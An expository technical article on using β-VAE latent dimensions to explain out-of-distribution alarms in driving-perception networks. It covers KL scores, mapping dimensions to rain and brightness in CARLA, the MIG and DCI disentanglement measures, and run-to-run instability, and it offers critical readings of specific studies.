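# Interpretable latent directions in generative models and their use in explaining out-of-distribution detectors

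## What generative models, latent dimensions and out-of-distribution detectors are

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that scores how much an input differs from the detector's training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers run these detectors beside neural networks that act on camera images, because those networks can give confident but wrong outputs on scenes their training didn't cover. The alarm is usually based on a single number, which doesn't show what is unusual about the scene. Some researchers look for the cause with generative models, which are networks trained to produce images like those in a given dataset.

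In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) trained NVIDIA's DAVE-II steering network on camera images from two scenes in a driving simulator. The network steered accurately in similar scenes. When they set the rain to 60%, heavier than in any training image, the steering drifted away from the correct values and the car crashed into a side wall. In another test, the brightness jumped from 20% to 50% after ten seconds, and the steering went wrong from that moment. A detector that gives one overall score could raise the same alarm in both tests.

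The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that if rain has spoiled the camera image, the car can switch to a controller that runs on radar or lidar. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, consider a driving model trained only on dry city streets. They suggest returning control to the human driver on a rural road whose hazards nobody has analysed. In rain, they prefer switching to a more conservative driving model if that is less risky than surprising an inattentive driver. These responses are proposals, and the 2021 driving experiments did not measure how much knowing the cause helps, because every alarm triggered the same switch to the simulator's autopilot.

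Rain, brightness and road type are *factors*, which are properties of the scene that can vary. Some papers call them features or generative factors. *OOD reasoning* means naming the factor that made an input out of distribution (OOD). In their main experiments, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained on images with 0 to 50% rain, 0 to 50% brightness, and road segments 1 to 3. An image with 60% rain is OOD because of the rain, and an image from road segment 7 is OOD because of the road, even in perfect weather.

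### The CARLA simulator

The ranges are this tidy because both groups worked in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built it on a commercial game engine and presented it in *CARLA* (2017). *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard research platform. The first version had 18 preset combinations of weather and lighting, and later versions let the user set each condition by number. The limits are set in the source file *WeatherParameters.h*, which allows 0 to 100 for cloudiness, precipitation and fog density, and −90 to 90 degrees for the altitude of the sun. A researcher can render the same street twice, changing only the rain, and know the true value of the rain each time.

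According to CARLA's *Python API reference* for version 0.9.11, each weather setting acts independently, so heavier rain does not produce puddles unless the user adds them. Real rain tends to bring clouds, wet roads and poor light, which makes real factors harder to separate than simulated ones. The same reference states that weather affects only the colour camera, not the physics or the other sensors. A car that switches from camera to lidar in a CARLA downpour therefore gets a clean lidar signal and dry-road grip, so switching sensors can look more effective in simulation than it would be on a road. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced a generative model that restyles the simulator's images from text prompts, including their weather and lighting.

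### How a variational autoencoder codes an image

Many generative models represent an image by a list of numbers, its latent code. Each coordinate of the code is a *latent dimension*, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. A *latent direction* is any line through that space along which images change, and a latent dimension is the special case where the line is a coordinate axis.

OOD reasoning has relied mainly on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder, and processes an image x in three steps:

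1. The encoder outputs two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The code is thus a small bell curve in each dimension, where an ordinary autoencoder would give a point.
2. The program draws a value from each curve by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Since all the randomness sits in ε, the training algorithm can still work out how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result.
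3. The decoder turns the drawn values back into an image.

Training adjusts both networks together to maximise

L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, averaged over the random draws, is large when the decoder's output matches the original image. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's bell curve and p(z) is the standard normal distribution. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. L is also a lower bound on log p(x), the log-likelihood that the model assigns to the image.

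Reconstruction is easiest when each image's curve in the latent space is narrow and far from all the others, but the KL term penalises that and pushes the curves into a shared region where they overlap. The same code can then come from more than one image, and the resulting reconstruction errors are smallest when images with neighbouring codes look alike. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) use this argument in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* to explain why a small step in the latent space tends to produce a small change in the picture.

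### The KL score

For one latent dimension the second term has a closed form, and OOD detectors use it as a score in its own right:

KL score = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

Kingma and Welling derive the score as the integral of q ln q, which is −½ ln 2π − ½(1 + ln σ²), minus the integral of q ln p, which is −½ ln 2π − ½(μ² + σ²).

Suppose an image has mean 0.2 and variance 0.9 in some dimension. Its KL score is ½(0.04 + 0.9 + 0.105 − 1), or about 0.02. Another image has mean 2 and variance 0.1 in the same dimension, so its score is ½(4 + 0.1 + 2.303 − 1), or about 2.70. If training images rarely scored above 1 in that dimension, the second image would stand out. But the formula squares the mean, so means of 2 and −2 give the same score when the variance is equal. If the dimension ran from dark scenes to bright ones, the KL score alone could not distinguish an image that is far too dark from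 one that is far too bright.

A dimension with a low KL score on every image carries little information about the images. Burgess and colleagues point out that it carries none if its mean is always 0 and its standard deviation is always 1. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe the informative dimensions of their model as the ones that cluster near mean 0 and log-variance 0, which seems inconsistent with this, since a log-variance of 0 is a standard deviation of 1. Their method does not depend on that description, because it chooses dimensions by how much the KL score varies from image to image.

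### β, disentanglement and the mapping

A β-VAE is a VAE with one extra number in the objective:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

A β-VAE with β = 1 is a plain VAE. A larger β penalizes information in the code more heavily, which usually makes reconstructions blurrier but makes each latent dimension more likely to follow a single factor. Burgess and colleagues showed this with pictures of a blob on a black background, where the only factors were the blob's horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread the two factors over four latent dimensions, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

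They also tested which factors a model encodes first when information is scarce, using a simplified model that received the true factors of small white shapes and had to pass them through a channel of adjustable capacity. At 3.1 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), only the position of the shape came through. Scale had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. They explain that position comes first because an error in it makes many pixels wrong at once. If the same holds for street scenes, a strong β could make the model drop a factor that changes few pixels, even if it matters a lot to the driver. β needs careful tuning in any case, as Ramakrishna and colleagues chose 1.4 for their CARLA images and found the latent space uninformative at 1.9. Work on the objective continues, and *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement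 Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) treats the β-VAE as a special case of a wider family.

*Disentanglement* is the degree to which each factor changes its own latent dimensions and no others. One factor may have several dimensions. The *mapping* is the table that links latent dimensions or directions to factors. Real mappings separate factors less cleanly than full disentanglement would. Ramakrishna and colleagues used a β-VAE with 30 latent dimensions and measured how much each dimension's KL score varied across scenes that differed mainly in rain, then across scenes that differed mainly in brightness. The results for three of the dimensions were as follows.

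| Latent dimension | Variation with rain | Variation with brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Each row is a rough *sensitivity profile*, which lists a dimension's responses to each factor when the factors change one at a time. In a perfectly disentangled model, every row would have at most one entry above zero. Here the mapping assigned rain to dimension 2 and brightness to dimension 25. These became the *reasoners*, the dimensions that the detector monitors at run time, each for a named factor. Dimension 2 varied almost as much with brightness as with rain, so the case for interpreting it as rain is weak.

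A *partition* is a group of training images, such as the rain scenes. Ramakrishna and colleagues use the term for a group in which one factor varies much more than the rest, while Rahiminasab and colleagues use it for a group in which every known factor is fixed or varies only within a narrow range.

### Models without a built-in encoder

All of this requires an encoder, a network that assigns a code to each camera image, and the other two common kinds of generative model lack one. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a second network that tries to tell those images from real ones. A researcher can add a third network to get a code for a given photograph, as *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) explains. *GAN Inversion* (2021) surveys this method, numerical searches for a code that reproduces the image,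 and hybrids of the two. A diffusion model adds Gaussian noise to an image step by step and trains a network to remove it. Adding noise takes the place of encoding, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Generative Models* (2026) both stress that this process is fixed in advance, not learned. The fully noised image is also as large as the original, as *Schrödinger Bridge Type Diffusion Models as an Extension of Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes, so there is no short list of coordinates to label. Diffusion autoencoders, the subject of *On Designing Diffusion Autoencoders for Efficient Generation and Representation Learning* (2025), are the exception because they add a learned latent variable that guides the denoising.

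### Why detectors moved from likelihood to the latent space

The standard measure of a detector is the *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random OOD image above a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate OOD images as more normal than in-distribution ones. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows how much AUROC can vary with brightness, which a test at normal brightness alone would miss. The detectors were trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and had to flag SVHN, photographs of house numbers, at different brightness levels. One detector reached 0.995 when the house numbers had a fifth of their normal brightness, 0.947 at normal brightness, and 0.312 at 1.8 times normal. Another rose from 0.809 to 0.965 over the same range.

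A generative model can fail badly as a detector when used in the obvious way, which is to reject any image to which it assigns a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a generative model that computes likelihoods exactly, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on new images. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.464 and images of house numbers scored 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model gave the house numbers the higher likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image. The same reversal appeared with VAEs and with PixelCNN, a model that generates an image pixel by pixel. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

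Likelihood here is a density, and a region can have high density but be so thin that it contains almost no probability. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that simple OOD images fall in such regions, which would also explain why these models never generate them. Their detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many independent ways images can vary around a given point, and it matches or beats the best earlier detectors built on the same models. Likelihood is therefore still useful, but *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons for the failure unresolved, and work on a fix continues in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

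Rahiminasab and colleagues cite the failure as the reason to compare codes in the latent space instead of using the decoder's output, and Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) repeat the argument in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*. The argument is weaker than it sounds because the KL score is one of the two terms in the VAE's bound on the likelihood, so a detector that uses it drops the reconstruction term but still relies on part of the suspect quantity. When Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's likelihood into its components, the latent term correctly ranked house numbers below CIFAR-10, but only slightly. A better reason to use the latent space is that it can help identify what caused an alarm. A likelihood is one number for the whole image, whereas a code has many coordinates, each of which can have its own score and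 threshold.

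## Finding which latent dimension responds to weather or lighting

A separate score for each latent dimension helps explain an alarm only if someone knows which factor that dimension represents. Training a VAE doesn't label the dimensions, so researchers have to work out what each one represents afterwards. They can look at decoded images or measure how the codes change with the weather or lighting.

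### Traversal

The simplest method is *traversal*. Burgess and colleagues encode an image into its latent values, then vary one dimension from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode an image at each step. Repeating this for each dimension gives one row of images per dimension, and a person names what changes along each row. If a street gets darker from left to right and nothing else changes, the dimension appears to represent brightness. Burgess and colleagues sort the rows by average KL divergence, so the dimensions that carry the most information come first.

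Traversing a model's latent dimensions can reveal one that controls lighting. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) found a lighting dimension in a model of synthetic 3D faces, and a plain VAE had one too. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, their β-VAE had dimensions for skin colour and image saturation. The plain VAE did worse on these photographs, where changing the dimension for head rotation also changed the expression, glasses and gender.

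The label a dimension gets depends on who is looking and how far they move it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, call such evaluation by eye weak, and their own figures illustrate the problem. They label one CelebA dimension "Mustache (shared with Glasses)" and another "Glasses (shared with Mustache)", so someone had to choose which attribute to name first. Some attributes appeared only when they moved a dimension in one of its two directions. The starting image also matters, since one β-VAE dimension changed the legs of some chairs but not consistently for all of them. The choice of β can also depend on the viewer, since Higgins and colleagues suggest using "visual inspection heuristics" to choose it when the images have no labels.

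Traversal is also limited as a way to explain OOD scores, because it tests the decoder while the KL score comes from the encoder. Even if changing dimension 6 darkens the decoded picture, a darker photograph may not change dimension 6, or may change other dimensions too. If the decoder can't render rain streaks, a traversal will never show them, even if the encoder's output changes in the rain.

### One model per factor

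Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, used a calculation on the encoder's output instead of a human viewer to find the responsive latent dimension. They worked with nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 real driving scenes, each 20 seconds long with a short written description. They used the descriptions to sort images into partitions by time of day, traffic and pedestrians. Each partition holds one factor at a set value or range while the other factors may vary.

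They trained a separate β-VAE for each factor, on images with only one value of it. The time-of-day model trained on 1,000 day images, and a validation set then mixed day with night. To choose among candidate models, they looked for the one that reproduced the validation images worst, on the reasoning that a good model of day should fail at night. All the candidates failed about equally, so they took the one with the lowest average KL score, which had β = 1.8 and 30 dimensions. Then they computed, for each dimension,

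KL difference = | mean KL score on training images − mean KL score on validation images |

and chose the dimension with the largest result. For time of day this was dimension 6. They set its alarm threshold at 4.0, the 75th percentile of the training scores, and it flagged 95% of 100 night images and 1% of 100 new day images.

Only 1% of the new day images scored above the threshold, which is suspiciously good. By design, a quarter of the training images scored above it, so about a quarter of the new day images should have too if they resembled the training set. The new day images apparently all came from one scene, which was probably an easy one.

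It's also unclear what dimension 6 represents. The training data contained no night images, so nothing in training would have led the model to give day and night their own dimension. Dimension 6 may encode how brightness varies during the day, with night as an extreme case. Or it may be where the encoder's output changes most on any unfamiliar image, in which case fog or a tunnel could also affect it. The KL difference provides only one entry of the sensitivity profile, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

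The ambiguity is plainer for the other two factors, traffic and pedestrians. Sundar and colleagues used the same images for both, training on light traffic without pedestrians and testing on heavy traffic with pedestrians. Based on their calculation, they chose dimension 15 for traffic, which flagged 74% of the OOD images, and dimension 30 for pedestrians, which flagged all of them. Yet none of their models could reproduce a pedestrian in a decoded image. Because the two factors changed together in the test, these results can't show which one either dimension follows. Their account of the traffic model is also inconsistent. In the text they favour a network with five dimensions, which could not have a dimension 15, but in the results table they list the network with 30.

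They add that the method became unreliable when the background varied a lot. Information about the background then spread over all the dimensions, and raising the number of dimensions to 100 did not help.

### One model for several factors

Three factors required three encoders running in parallel, and more factors would require more encoders. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore trained a single β-VAE and looked for a different latent dimension for each factor, using partitions in which that factor varies most.

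The CARLA training set consisted of eight scenes with 750 images each. Three scenes with 5%, 40% and 50% rain made up the rain partition, and three with 9%, 25% and 40% brightness made up the brightness partition. The other two scenes had neither rain nor added brightness. Each partition varied mainly in its own factor, but brightness in the rain scenes was either 0% or 10%, rain in the brightness scenes was either 0% or 5%, and the scenes used two different roads.

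Their worked example of a rain partition isolates rain much less well. It pairs a scene at 22% rain and 9% brightness with one at 50% for both (in the journal version of Ramakrishna and colleagues, the first scene has 0% brightness). Brightness changes more than rain between the scenes, so a dimension that responded only to brightness would be labeled "rain".

For real photographs, a person has to set the cut-offs between factor values. In nuImages, a set of street photographs related to nuScenes, the labels mostly describe objects such as cars and pedestrians, and several factors often change at once.

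Given the partitions and a trained network, the mapping takes five steps:

1. Encode every frame of a scene and compute the KL score of each latent dimension.
2. For each pair of successive frames, take the absolute difference between the two KL scores in each dimension.
3. Average these differences over the scene, which gives one number per dimension and scene.
4. Compute the variance of that number across the scenes of the partition.
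5. Keep the m dimensions with the highest variance, and make the top one the reasoner for the partition's factor.

They set m to 4 by judgement. The dimensions kept for at least one partition together form the overall detector, which is meant to detect OOD images of every kind. Their method allows more than one reasoner per factor, but they used one for each in CARLA because they considered the simulated factors largely uncorrelated.

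Steps 2 and 3 can discard a dimension that responds strongly to rain. Each of these training scenes had a single rain setting, so differences between successive frames mostly reflect how much a KL score fluctuates as the car moves, not how far rain shifts it. Suppose one dimension scores exactly 0.5 in every frame at 5% rain, 2.0 at 40% and 2.5 at 50%. Its score distinguishes all three rain levels, but successive frames never differ, so all three scene averages are 0, their variance is 0, and the procedure discards it. Now suppose another dimension's score changes between frames by 0.1 on average in the first scene, 0.4 in the second and 0.7 in the third. The sample variance of those averages is 0.09, which equals the highest value in the real rain partition.

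Flicker may still be a usable sign of rain, since the streaks fall in different places in each frame. Its link to brightness is less direct. The procedure makes more sense for scenes where the factor changes gradually from frame to frame, and Ramakrishna and colleagues mention that a lack of such scenes is an obstacle in real data. When each scene has only one setting, comparing averages, as Sundar and colleagues did, would be a better choice, and it would have found the rain gauge in the example.

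The variance in step 4 is also computed from only three scene averages per dimension. If these averages were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of their variance would be as large as the variance itself, so adding a few scenes could easily change the ranking. Because the scenes of a partition did not all use the same road, some of the variance attributed to rain or brightness may come from differences in the roadside buildings.

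### How far the profiles overlap

The published results give the variance for the top four dimensions in each partition. Brightness produced larger values overall, so the table below also shows each value as a share of the total of the four listed for the same factor. A dash means the dimension was not among the top four.

| Latent dimension | Variance with rain | Share | Variance with brightness | Share |
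|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (rain reasoner) | 0.09 | 41% | 0.07 | 18% |
| 25 (brightness reasoner) | 0.06 | 27% | 0.16 | 41% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 23% | 0.09 | 23% |
| 20 | – | – | 0.07 | 18% |
| 29 | 0.02 | 9% | – | – |

Dimension 25 looks more selective on the raw values, where it is 2.7 times as sensitive to brightness as to rain, while dimension 2 is 1.3 times as sensitive to rain as to brightness. Dimension 2 looks more selective on the shares, with a ratio of 2.3 compared with 1.5 for dimension 25. Comparing raw values assumes that the two partitions are equally strong tests, and comparing shares assumes that the four listed dimensions respond equally to both factors in total. Both assumptions have little support, so it isn't clear which reasoner is more selective.

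The two reasoners' profiles overlap heavily on both the raw values and the shares. Plotted as arrows on a plane with rain on one axis and brightness on the other, they are about 32 degrees apart on the raw values and 33 on the shares, compared with 90 degrees in a perfectly disentangled model. Dimension 0 would not help distinguish the factors, at least on the shares, where it splits evenly.

In the rain partition, the brightness reasoner varied two-thirds as much as the rain reasoner. In the brightness partition, the rain reasoner varied a little under half as much as the brightness reasoner. A change in one factor should therefore affect both reasoners, and only a well-chosen threshold can prevent the wrong one from raising an alarm. Ramakrishna and colleagues propose naming both factors as the cause when a dimension is sensitive to both, but they intended this for correlated factors and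 did not apply it to their simulated rain and brightness.

Their text and table also disagree about which dimensions belong to each factor. The text lists five dimensions per partition, although m was 4, and ranks dimension 20 third for rain, ahead of dimension 0. If the text is right, dimension 20 has a rain variance between 0.05 and 0.06, close to its 0.07 for brightness, which makes it another mixed dimension. If the table is right, its rain variance is at most 0.02, and it responds to brightness more cleanly than the reasoner does.

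In a short forerunner of the study, *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues used the same β and number of dimensions on a different set of CARLA images. They assigned rain to dimension 30 and illumination to dimension 3, and stated that each encodes only its own factor. This conclusion is stronger than the later study's, but they gave no sensitivity figures for either dimension, so readers cannot check for the kind of overlap that the later table shows.

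CARLA can change the rain alone, so a researcher could get a cleaner measurement by rendering the same frames at several rain levels, then at several brightness levels, and recording how far the mean and variance of each dimension move. The road and traffic would stay the same, so they would not account for the shifts. Recording the mean would also catch changes of sign, which the KL score misses.

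### Choosing the network with the mutual information gap

Before researchers can map latent dimensions to weather or lighting, they need a trained network, which means choosing its β and number of dimensions. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose both using the *mutual information gap* (MIG), a measure of disentanglement introduced by Chen and colleagues.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For a latent dimension z and a factor v it is

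I(z; v) = H(z) − H(z|v),

where H(z) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of z, and H(z|v) is the uncertainty that remains once v is known. It is zero only if the two are independent. To get the MIG, find the dimension z₁ with the most information about each factor and the runner-up z₂, and then compute

MIG = average over factors of [I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v)] / H(v).

The result lies between 0 and 1. For example, rain with three equally common levels has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the best dimension carries 0.9 nats about the rain level and the second-best carries 0.2, rain contributes 0.7/1.10, or 0.64. If both carry 0.9 nats, rain contributes 0.

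Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest score so that the gap shrinks when a second dimension duplicates the first, or when the factors lie at an angle to the coordinate axes and several dimensions each hold part of the information about each factor. An older measure by Higgins and colleagues trains a linear classifier to recognise which factor they held fixed in pairs of images. Chen and colleagues object that this measure can't detect whether each factor lines up with a single dimension, as it must if a reasoner is to be a single dimension.

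However, the MIG only measures whether each factor has one main dimension, not whether each dimension has one main factor. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that on simple data a large β can gather all the factors in one dimension and still give a high MIG. This would be the worst outcome for OOD reasoning, because the same dimension would become the reasoner for both rain and brightness. Conversely, if two dimensions both responded only to rain, rain would contribute almost nothing to the MIG, although either dimension would make a good reasoner.

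Ramakrishna and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search for the settings with the highest MIG. The program trains networks with a few random settings and computes the MIG of each. It then fits a statistical model of how the MIG depends on β and the number of dimensions, and tries the settings with the largest expected improvement. After 16 trials and 837 minutes, it reached β = 1.4 and 30 dimensions, with a MIG of 0.0018. An exhaustive grid search of 360 combinations found the same settings, with a MIG of 0.0017, in 10,925 minutes. Random search took 1,200 minutes, and its best MIG was 0.00032, at β = 1.5 and 40 dimensions.

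Bayesian optimisation took little compute to search the chosen range, but the range may have been wrong. It ran from 30 to 200 dimensions, and the best network had 30, so a smaller one might have scored higher. The nuImages network also ended up with 30 dimensions, at β = 1.1 and a MIG of 0.0006. The forerunner selected 30 as well, the smallest of the nine sizes it tested, with a MIG of 0.000072.

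### What a MIG of 0.0018 means

All of these values are close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Each factor took three levels in its CARLA partition, so if the levels were equally common, a MIG of 0.0018 corresponds to an average gap of about 0.002 nats between the two most informative dimensions. Either the best dimension carries almost no information about its factor, or the second-best carries nearly as much. The MIG cannot distinguish these cases, and neither justifies naming a single dimension after a factor.

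Ramakrishna and colleagues nevertheless call the latent space partially disentangled, meaning that its dimensions fall into two clusters, with the most informative in one and the less informative in the other. The term describes how many dimensions the model uses, so it can apply even when every informative dimension mixes rain with brightness. They also expect a partially disentangled model to have mostly the same top dimensions in every partition, whereas full disentanglement would produce different ones. "Partially disentangled" can therefore fairly describe a compact code, but it is little evidence that dimension 2 represents rain. The compact code may still have been useful, as the networks they tuned on the MIG included the best detector in their comparison.

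The MIG from Ramakrishna and colleagues is also hard to compare with values from other studies, which compute it differently. Ramakrishna and colleagues drew 500 samples per latent dimension and averaged the result over five repeats. In the original definition, Chen and colleagues make a full pass through the dataset and draw 10,000 samples for each value of a factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the means of the codes from 10,000 images and sorts them into 20 bins. Sampling adds the encoder's noise to the codes, and *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), which computes the MIG both ways, reports that it is lower with sampled codes, as expected. This could explain part of the difference from studies that use means, but not from the original definition, which also uses samples.

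The partitions matter more because each rain level occurred in only one scene of the rain partition, so information about the rain level was also information about the scene. A dimension that encoded a building could score as well as one that encoded the rain. If many dimensions distinguished the scenes, the second-highest score would be close to the highest, and the MIG would be low even if one dimension represented rain well. Benchmarks that vary the factors independently don't have this problem.

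Sampling error could also be larger than the gap. If the estimate used 500 codes in total, spread over 20 bins and three rain levels, a dimension unrelated to rain would appear to carry about 0.04 nats of information about it, with a scatter of about 0.009. Subtracting the runner-up would remove most of the 0.04 but not the scatter. Averaging five independent repeats would reduce the scatter to about 0.004 nats, still twice the gap used to choose the network.

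*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes the mutual information gap (MIG) using a matrix of the mutual information between every factor and every latent dimension. The score uses only the two largest entries for each factor, but the full matrix is a set of sensitivity profiles. Ramakrishna and colleagues used mutual information to choose the network but frame-to-frame KL differences to choose the reasoners, so the dimension with the most information about rain may not be dimension 2.

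## Why the mapping changes from one training run to the next

A mapping applies to one trained network, and engineers retrain a β-VAE when they add new scenes or change a setting. Even retraining with the same images and settings can produce a different network, because the initial weights, the order of the images and the noise added to the codes are all random. A number called the *random seed* fixes these random choices. If the seed changes, the dimension that responded to rain may respond to something else, and a reasoner that still uses the old mapping could report the wrong factor.

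### Swapped, mixed and missing factors

If dimension 2 follows rain in the first training run, dimension 17 may follow it in the second, because the training objective doesn't depend on the order of the dimensions. The direction is also arbitrary, so higher values may mean more rain in the first run and less in the second. Both changes are harmless once someone has matched the dimensions of the two networks. The change of direction doesn't affect the KL score, because its formula squares the mean.

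Mixing is worse than reordering because renumbering the dimensions can't undo it. If dimensions 2 and 25 both respond partly to rain and partly to brightness, neither factor has its own dimension. The code may still contain all the information, so someone with labelled images could look for the combination of dimensions that varies with rain.

Rain may also be missing from the new code altogether. Since the KL term penalises information in the code, a factor that changes few pixels may get a dimension in one run and none in the next. Matching and rotating the dimensions can't recover information the encoder discarded, so the only remedy is to retrain the model.

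These changes can occur together, and a retrained β-VAE in the next section ended up with one dimension selected for both rain and city.

### Why the images leave the axes open

Two latent dimensions are enough to show where mixing comes from. A VAE's decoder generates images from codes that follow the standard normal distribution, whose density in two dimensions is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

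The density depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the plane by an angle θ gives the new coordinates

z₁′ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ and z₂′ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ,

for which z₁′² + z₂′² = z₁² + z₂². Rotation also preserves areas, so the new coordinates have exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

Suppose one decoder draws rain according to z₁ and brightness according to z₂. A second decoder rotates its input back by θ, then applies the first decoder. If the codes are standard normal, both decoders produce the same distribution of images. But at θ = 45°, raising the second decoder's first input, z₁′, by 1 adds 0.71 to the rain value and subtracts 0.71 from the brightness value, so the second decoder mixes the factors. Both decoders fit the training images equally well, so those images give no basis for choosing between them.

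For a detector with one threshold per dimension, the rotation can change whether an alarm sounds. Suppose an image of heavy rain has means 2 and 0 in the two dimensions, with variance 0.1 in both. Its KL scores are 2.70 and 0.70. After a rotation of 45°, both means are 1.41 and both scores are 1.70. The total is 3.40 either way, but with a threshold of 2 on each dimension, the rain alarm sounds before the rotation and no alarm does after it.

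### The impossibility theorem

A normal distribution is unusually symmetric, so one might hope to escape the problem by choosing another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this doesn't work as long as the latent dimensions are independent. Let z have d > 1 dimensions and a density that is a product of one density per dimension. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible codes onto itself, with two properties:

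- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, so a small change in any coordinate of the input changes every coordinate of the output.

The proof constructs f in four steps.

1. Replace each coordinate by the probability of drawing a smaller value. This gives independent coordinates, uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the normal distribution function to each coordinate, which gives independent standard normal coordinates.
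3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space, so the result is still standard normal, but each coordinate now depends on all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1, to return to the original distribution.

Only step 3 mixes the coordinates, since the other steps treat them one at a time. Locatello and colleagues set A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. In two dimensions, v = (0.5, 0.87) gives a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5), and other choices of v give infinitely many other matrices.

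A method that learns only from images therefore cannot distinguish a world with factors z from one with factors f(z). If its code perfectly disentangles one set of factors, it completely entangles the other.

The theorem covers only factorised distributions, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others. It applies to learning without labels in any generative model, with no assumptions about the network or the data. Real images may have structure that a suitable network can exploit, so the researchers conclude that disentanglement needs built-in preferences that suit the data, not that it is impossible.

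The theorem also doesn't imply that two runs will disagree. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. If the variances differ enough, it gives the same axes every time, even if those axes don't correspond to anything in the scene. Experiments are needed to measure how much VAEs vary from run to run.

### Seeds against settings

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six variants of the VAE, each at six regularisation strengths, and trained every combination on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per dataset. All the models had ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture, and the researchers scored each one on six measures of disentanglement.

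On Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, models trained with a bad setting but a good random seed often scored higher than models with a good setting but a bad seed. Across the whole study, the choice of VAE variant explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Variant and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the remaining 41% to the seed.

Locatello and colleagues also looked for ways to recognise a good run without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the overall training objective showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. When the dataset and measure stayed the same, the chosen settings carried over to new seeds, doing at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes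 to tune a network on labelled simulator images and use the same settings on real photographs. Locatello and colleagues describe the datasets used in this field as toy-like, so the percentages may not hold for street scenes, but there is little reason to expect street scenes to be easier.

### The DCI score and newer measurements

Many seed studies report the DCI score, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, the three properties that Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed to measure. In practice "DCI" often means the disentanglement part alone. Locatello and colleagues compute it by training decision trees to predict each factor from the latent dimensions and recording how important each dimension was to each prediction. They convert the importances of dimension i into shares that add up to 1 and take the entropy Hᵢ of those shares, which is 0 if the dimension matters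 for one factor only and 1 if it matters equally for all of them. The score is

DCI = Σᵢ ρᵢ (1 − Hᵢ),

where ρᵢ is dimension i's share of all the importance.

With two factors, a dimension whose importance is 90% rain and 10% brightness contributes 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 before weighting. With a 60% and 40% split, it contributes 0.03. If these two dimensions carry equal weight, the DCI is 0.28. Unlike the MIG, the DCI measures whether each dimension has one main factor, so it is closer to what a reasoner needs.

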